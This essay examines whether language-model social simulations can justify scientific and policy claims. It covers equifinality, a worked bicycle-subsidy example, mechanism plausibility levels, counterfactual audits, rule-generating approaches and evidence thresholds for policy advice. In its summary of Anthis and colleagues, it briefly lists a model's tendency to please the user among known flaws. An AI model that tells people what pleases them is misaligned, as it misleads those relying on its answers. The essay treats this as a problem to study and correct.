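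The PIMMUR audit suggests running famous experiments, undisguised, on language models trained only on old texts. One such model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and training data that stops around 1930, before the work of Heider and Schelling or the prisoner's dilemma. If its agents produced balanced triads, as Heider's theory predicts, they could not have learned the theory from a textbook. The training data also predates social media and COVID-19 vaccines, so such a model could test whether a classic result depends on recall but couldn't simulate a present-day population.

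## What does a match with real aggregates justify?

A simulation can match real figures published after its model's knowledge cutoff, keep matching them when researchers reword the prompts, and still be wrong about a policy's effects. This is because very different populations can produce the same total, and a policy may affect them in opposite ways.

Suppose an electric bicycle costs $1,000 and 30 of every 100 households in a town buy one. Two simulated towns both reproduce that 30%. In each, households buy if they value the bicycle at or above the price they pay. In town A, that value depends only on how useful the bicycle is. In town B, 15 of every 100 households also take pride in paying full price for something green. That pride is worth $400 to each of them, and they lose it if the government pays part of the bill.

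| | Households | Worth without subsidy | Worth with subsidy | Buys at $1,000 | Buys at $800, subsidized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 30 | $1,100 | $1,100 | Yes | Yes |
| | 20 | $900 | $900 | No | Yes |
| | 50 | $500 | $500 | No | No |
| Town B | 15 | $1,100 | $700 | Yes | No |
| | 15 | $1,100 | $1,100 | Yes | Yes |
| | 5 | $900 | $900 | No | Yes |
| | 65 | $500 | $500 | No | No |

Both simulations fit perfectly before the subsidy, but a $200 subsidy raises sales from 30 to 50 in town A and cuts them from 30 to 20 in town B. More data of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. If the price has always been $1,000, even ten years of sales figures contain no information about how households respond to a lower price.

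Language models sometimes get the direction of a response wrong, as Mao and colleagues found for the effect of homelessness on drug use. Different procedures can also produce similar aggregates. In the Chicago simulation, the language model and a single-threshold rule ended with nearly the same Black–White index.

Modellers call this problem equifinality. Taillandier and colleagues describe an older remedy, pattern-oriented modelling, in which a model has to reproduce several real patterns together, at different levels and over different periods. A modeller of the bicycle market might require the right total sales, the right sales in each neighbourhood and the right response to a past discount. Each extra pattern eliminates some candidate rules. With explicit rules, the modeller can also see which assumption caused a failure. Taillandier and colleagues argue that a language model turns equifinality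 into an "epistemic barrier", because nobody can inspect the decision procedure inside it. That may be a little too strong, since a researcher can still reject a language model that fails the discount test, but they can't find the faulty assumption and correct it.

### What each side holds

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis and colleagues argue that five problems with these simulations are tractable: answers that are too alike, errors about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, "alienness" (reaching humanlike answers by a process unlike human thought), and failure in situations unlike those already studied. They point out that most studies have used only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a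 false one.

Their best evidence is a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments. On a measure adjusted for errors in the human data, GPT-4 scored 91%, ordinary people 84% and GPT-3.5 82%. Experts, where their forecasts were available, did about as well as GPT-4. Anthis and colleagues note that nobody reported how GPT-4 did on the experiments that people found hard to predict. A simulation would be most useful for those experiments.

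Larooij and Törnberg are more doubtful. They argue that rule-based simulations have been justified either by careful fitting to data or, like Schelling's, by being so simple that anyone can follow how the result comes about. Language models make fitting harder because of their biases and randomness, and simulations that use them lose that simplicity. Larooij and Törnberg think rule-based simulation already had problems, since researchers who tried to replicate its results almost always failed and some findings turned out to be software bugs. Most papers in their survey relied mainly on subjective evidence, which persuaded them that language models had made an old problem worse.

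The two camps hardly disagree about how to use the method now. Larooij and Törnberg also suggest that its most productive role is in early-stage theorizing. The camps differ over whether the method will get much further.

Wu and colleagues propose that if simulated people vary too little but are right on average, researchers may describe the general shape of a collective pattern. They should be cautious about its exact proportions and shouldn't interpret the path of any individual agent. If the average is wrong as well, researchers may learn nothing reliable about people from the simulation. Of the 21 influential studies Wu and colleagues reviewed, 18 already kept to general collective patterns.

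Li and Tao argue that much of the problem lies outside the agents. The same people behave differently under another voting rule, recommendation algorithm or system of fines, so a simulation that consists only of agents exchanging messages leaves out much of what drives real behaviour. Such a simulation may be unable to represent a policy. For example, a platform that limits the spread of false stories changes what people see, which is a different intervention from telling each agent about the limit in its prompt.

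### Must the individuals be right?

Wu and colleagues say that individual agents don't always need to be realistic for a simulation to match aggregate patterns. They cite simulations in which crude agents produce realistic group behavior, such as flocks that form from three simple rules. Taillandier and colleagues worry more about errors that grow or settle as agents influence each other, for example when a tendency to agree produces a false consensus.

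Much of this disagreement goes away once the question is specific. In the bicycle example, a simulation could assign every purchase to the wrong household and still predict the effect of the subsidy, as long as the right number of households changed their minds in each direction. The simulated responses to whatever the policy changes must therefore be right in aggregate, though not for each individual, and data collected before the policy may not reveal how people will respond.

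Taillandier and colleagues propose a test of whether the agents' interaction contributes anything. The researcher keeps the network and the rules of the environment, but replaces each language-model agent with a random draw from fixed probabilities, set to match how often the language-model agents made each choice. If the collective result stays the same, within a margin chosen beforehand, then the agents' conversations do not help explain it. The replacement agents need no further model calls, so the test takes little extra computation. Taillandier and colleagues report no results from it.

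### Can a black box explain anything?

A rule-based agent carries out a fixed instruction. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a language model instead interprets a description of an instruction, so the researcher doesn't know exactly which rule the agents followed. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such simulations may therefore lose the clarity that made simple models worth having.

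But a readable rule can also mislead. Larooij and Törnberg mention a common complaint that Schelling's model made segregation look like the natural result of individual preferences and left out causes such as redlining, the refusal of mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is even simpler, and Zhao and colleagues cite a review which found that more than 16,000 articles on the dilemma since 1960 had explained very little of what social scientists want to know. Researchers can spot a wrong rule more easily when it is readable, but they still have to compare it with people's behaviour to know whether it is right.

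There is also some evidence about what happens inside the models. Anthis and colleagues cite Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments. Its internal activity predicted people's brain scans more consistently than that of the model it was built from, and both did better than a traditional cognitive model. This suggests some overlap with human processing, but it falls well short of showing that the model decides as people do.

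Zhao and colleagues offer a way to judge such claims, the Mechanism Plausibility Scale. A simulation moves up a level each time its makers add something that could turn out to be false. Their example is a simulated social network:

| Level | What the researchers have supplied | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and share, and the researchers watch |
| 1 | A defined target that the simulation reproduces | Opinions cluster into opposing camps |
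| 2 | A hypothesis linking parts of the simulation to real causes | The feed causes the clustering by promoting popular posts |
| 3 | Evidence that could contradict the hypothesis | Opinions start from survey data, and weakening the feed's effect reduces the clustering, as in earlier research |

At level 1, any method of producing the pattern is acceptable, including a prompt that practically dictates it. The simulation may forecast well under similar conditions, as a barometer forecasts rain. But moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a level 1 simulation likewise can't show what a new intervention would do. They find that many studies still use level 1 simulations for that purpose.

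The scale also helps with the black box, because an explanation can stop at a chosen depth. If the agents respond to posts as real users do, a researcher who wants to know whether a feed divides a network can take their decisions as given, much as a traffic engineer does with drivers' decisions. But the same simulation can't explain why people prefer posts they agree with.

The scale's weakness is that any relevant evidence is enough to reach level 3. Each field judges the quality of that evidence by its own standards. The Chicago simulation would probably qualify because it included a run without race in the prompt, although that run couldn't show whether a language model was needed. Zhao and colleagues accept that level 3 needs finer grades.

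### Would the fit survive a change?

Anthis and colleagues expect that as models are trained on more records of purchases, journeys and conversations, more of the behaviour that interests social scientists will lie between cases the models have seen. Wu and colleagues are less hopeful, objecting that many so-called predictions reproduce events that had already happened, and that the models may do so by drawing on their training data.

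The evidence on whether a match in one setting carries over to another is mostly discouraging. Cross and colleagues took agents that had reproduced one experiment and ran them in another, where three of six known human effects appeared. Wu and colleagues compare three studies of cooperation that seem to contradict each other. In one, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 kept cooperating with opponents who defected up to 30% of the time. In another, models never cooperated again after an opponent defected. In the third, most models used up a shared resource. The studies used different models, games and prompts, so all three may be accurate, which is a good reason not to assume that a result from one game holds in another.

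Taillandier and colleagues suggest testing this with a counterfactual audit. The researcher changes one input, for example by reversing a price incentive, and checks whether the agents' choices shift in the direction that theory predicts. This would detect agents whose choices have nothing to do with price, but it wouldn't show whether the real town is like town A or town B. Standard theory predicts that a lower price raises sales, so town A would pass and town B would fail, even if the real town were like B. The audit needs data on how real people responded, such as sales during an earlier discount.

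### Rules that a person can read

Some researchers keep the language model out of the running simulation. Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, use it to propose rules. A researcher describes the problem, and the language model suggests which variables matter, writes a decision rule and turns it into code. The researcher can change or reject any of this. The simulation then runs as an ordinary agent-based model.

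They first described Schelling's setting without giving his rule. The board had 300 agents and 100 empty squares, and the description said that people prefer neighbours like themselves. The language model proposed this:

signal = α × (share of like neighbours) + (1 − α) × (share of neighbouring squares that are empty)

Each agent has a preference for a uniform neighbourhood, a number between 0 and 1, and moves if the signal is below it. The board separated into clusters, much as Schelling's did. Segregation peaked when the preference was between 0.5 and 0.6 and was lowest below 0.1 and above 0.7.

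The extra term for empty squares seems to change the core mechanism, although Tang and Törnberg see it as only making a hidden assumption explicit. With equal weights, an agent with two empty squares around it and only like neighbours scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. If its preference is 0.7, it leaves even though all its neighbours are of its own kind. The term also makes agents more willing to stay when there are empty squares nearby, which is odd if those squares stand for places to move to. The proposed rule is therefore a different and rather questionable model of house-hunting. However, a reader can discover this with a line of arithmetic, which would not be possible if a language model made the decisions itself.

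Tang and Törnberg acknowledge that the model may have remembered Schelling. Their second case was the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who believe they are in the minority stop speaking up. The simulated population was 80% human users and 20% AI-driven accounts that always spoke. About 80% of the human users in the minority fell silent, and amplifying minority views closed the gap with the majority. This is a weak test of original reasoning because the theory dates from 1974, others had already simulated it, and the researchers told the model that people in a minority speak less for fear of isolation. Neither case includes data on real people.

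Written rules still run after a developer withdraws the language model, take almost no computing power to repeat thousands of times, and let other researchers argue about them line by line. But language models were supposed to solve the problem of modellers making up the rules, and now the language model makes them up instead. Agents also lose the ability to hold a conversation or respond to an event that nobody foresaw. The equation in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* is a compromise, since it summarizes hundreds of actual decisions by a language model, but it too inherits whatever the model gets wrong about people.

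### From brainstorming to policy

The amount of evidence a simulation needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Anthis and colleagues order the uses of simulations from pilot studies to evaluations of policies that nobody could try on people. The tests suggested below for each use combine their proposals with those of their critics.

Generating hypotheses requires the least of a simulation. It doesn't have to match real data, because someone will check its ideas by other means. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project in which Li, Das and Shirado built simulations with a university's emergency planners. The planners doubted the predictions, but mistakes in the simulated evacuations reminded them of things they knew and hadn't written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps. For this use, it is enough that the simulation produces useful ideas that wouldn't have come from the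 same people or from asking the same language model directly.

A pilot study also has to get effect sizes roughly right, because researchers use its results to decide how many people to recruit. To test whether a simulation can do this, a researcher can simulate several finished studies and compare the sample sizes it implies with those the real data support. Bisbee and colleagues' simulated survey would have failed this test, because it implied far too small a sample.

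A researcher may next want to show that a certain mechanism could produce a pattern. The pattern should then disappear when the researcher removes the mechanism, and it should survive a robustness audit of the kind Ye and colleagues propose. If the mechanism depends on how agents respond to each other, the pattern should also fail to appear when random draws replace the agents. Passing these tests supports the claim that the mechanism could produce the pattern. To claim that it does so in reality, the researcher needs data on individual responses, and several real patterns that competing mechanisms can't all reproduce.

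Forecasting under stable conditions requires a different kind of evidence. Zhao and colleagues accept that a predictive model may not need a plausible mechanism if people can check it against outcomes. The right test is whether a series of forecasts made after the model's knowledge cutoff beats simple methods such as repeating last month's figure. Passing this test doesn't show that the model will forecast well when conditions change. For example, accurate forecasts of bicycle sales at a constant price are no reason to trust the model's forecast of sales under a subsidy.

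Policy advice needs the most evidence, because the adviser claims to know what a change would cause. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a two-stage protocol in which a simulation first reproduces known experiments and then makes new predictions. The second stage is the important one for policy. The researcher should publish the predicted effect before the intervention happens, along with forecasts from human experts and from a simple rule. As of 2025, Anthis and colleagues had not seen any simulation study register its predictions this way.

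One correct prediction would be little evidence that a simulation can forecast the effects of policies. If it guessed at random whether each of 20 policies would raise or lower an outcome, it would get at least 15 right about 2% of the time, so 15 correct directions would be fair evidence of skill. The 20 must include enough policies that did nothing or backfired, because if 15 worked as intended, a program that always predicted success would also get 15 right. The policies should also resemble the one under consideration and have been tried in a similar population, and the predicted effect sizes should be close enough that the errors wouldn't change the decision.

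Anthis and colleagues suggest testing the components on people when a policy is too large to try out. That helps, but components that are correct individually can still interact wrongly. A government can often do better by introducing the policy in one region at a time. The researcher predicts the effect in the second region before the policy begins there, then does the same for the third. Comparing these forecasts with the results helps the government decide whether to trust them while it can still stop the rollout.

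Zhao and colleagues give a cautionary example from before language models. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team at Imperial College London projected a huge number of deaths in Britain without severe restrictions. Several governments acted on the projection, although later analysis suggested that the model may have been fit only for illustration, and outsiders could not at first inspect its code. Because governments did impose restrictions, nobody can check what would have happened in Britain without them. The emergency planners began to trust their simulation when it matched what they remembered of a graduation ceremony. But the ceremony was a familiar event under familiar conditions, and an evacuation would not be.
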